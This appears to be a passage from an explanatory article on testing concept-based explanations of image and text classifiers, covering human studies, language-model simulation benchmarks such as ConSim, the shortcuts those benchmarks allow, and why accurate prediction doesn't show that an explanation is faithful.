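The scores for heatmaps and for no explanation are identical to those Colin and colleagues had published, so they come from people recruited for the earlier study. Some of CRAFT's lead could therefore reflect differences between the two groups of participants. Such differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 62% to 94%, but they could easily explain a one-point difference on "leaves".

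Colin and colleagues also checked whether common measures of faithfulness predict which heatmaps are useful, and none did. They point out that an explanation can be faithful but too complex to use. For example, a complete list of the network's weights determines every prediction, but no one could mentally apply it to a photo. A low utility score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

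### Language models in place of people

Paying participants to test one method in one scenario cost about $50, so comparing many methods on many networks soon becomes expensive. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the participants with language models and ran more than 24,000 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. It used text classifiers instead of image classifiers. One predicted a person's profession from a short biography, and others classified the sentiment of film reviews or the emotion in tweets.

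The procedure resembles the one for people. The language model first reads a description of the task, a list of concepts and how much each concept matters to each class. It may then see 20 example texts with the classifier's predictions. Finally, it guesses the classifier's predictions for 20 new texts. The classifier got half of the texts wrong. Concepts are presented in one of two ways. The simpler one, which worked better, shows each concept as the five words that activate it most.

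NMF came first overall. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions, tied for second. Single neurons used as concepts came next. PCA and SVD came last, below giving no explanation. NMF also ranked first in the results from two versions of Gemini 1.5.

This agrees with ICE's study, in which people found NMF's concepts much easier to match than PCA's. However, NMF could run only on two networks that Poché and colleagues had modified to produce non-negative activations, and on one of them single neurons did better than NMF. The sparse autoencoders also lacked recent improvements. The team cautions that nobody has shown people would produce the same ranking.

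The explanations helped only when the team hid the class names, for instance by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, a language model can work out the profession from the biography without considering how the classifier would decide.

A follow-up paper, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), broadly reproduced the ranking, with semi-NMF in place of NMF, and then examined what the language models were doing. With real class names, models that saw no examples or explanations still matched more than 70% of the classifier's predictions on several datasets. Always giving the correct label would match only 50%, so these models must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors, perhaps because the same texts confuse both.

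The content of the concepts made surprisingly little difference. In a task to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder produced words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" for dentists, while SVD gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the dentist class. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. The team invented a baseline whose concepts are just the class names, and it beat every real method. The baseline contains nothing about how the classifier works, but it lets the language model match "Class_0" to "surgeon" and then classify the texts itself.

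The first ranking may have the same weakness. NMF may have come first partly because its concepts give away the hidden names. In an example from *ConSim*, one NMF concept consists of the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", and others identify nurses, surgeons and journalists just as plainly. The language models in the follow-up were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and didn't reason before answering. Stronger models might make better use of the explanations, but they would probably also be better at exploiting the shortcuts.

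### Correct predictions from a wrong explanation

People can recognise a concept that the network doesn't depend on. If we replaced the head H with one that ignores wheels, the wheel crops would look the same and people would name and match them as easily as before, but the concept would no longer affect any class score. Success at finding intruders, naming or matching therefore can't show that an explanation is faithful.

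Prediction is the closest to a test of faithfulness, because people's answers are checked against the network's own outputs. But people can also predict correctly from a false explanation. Suppose a network recognises basketball by the jerseys alone, but people are told that it uses the ball. Of 50 basketball photos, 46 show both, two show only a jersey and two show only a ball. Someone who believes the explanation will answer "basketball" whenever there is a ball, and will agree with the network on the 46 photos that show both, or 92%.

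An explanation can also help people by teaching them about the classes instead of the network. Crops of typical leaves may show people how to tell the two groups of leaves apart. If the network is usually right, they will then predict its answers better without knowing how it decides, much as the language models did once they had the hidden names. Learning about the classes can't help on "foxes", where the network is wrong half the time, and neither ACE nor CRAFT helped there.

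Of the three scenarios, "husky or wolf" gives the best evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers knew in advance that the network relied on the background. An explanation that pointed to the animals' faces would probably have failed. Even so, the results can't distinguish a network that responds to the texture of snow from one that responds to large white areas, because people who learn to look for snow will do well in either case.

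Colin and colleagues describe an even more direct test, in which other researchers used synthetic images to control which features biased a network and asked people to identify those features. Neither of the two kinds of explanation they tested, one of which was based on concepts, made people more accurate than no explanation did. CRAFT's success with huskies and wolves may therefore not extend to subtler biases.

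A stricter version of the benchmark would choose test images on which rival explanations disagree. For the basketball network, the test could use ten photos with a jersey and a ball, ten with only a jersey, ten with only a ball and ten with neither. People who believe that the network looks for the ball would predict its output correctly on 20 of the 40, no better than guessing, while people who know that it looks for jerseys would be correct on all 40.
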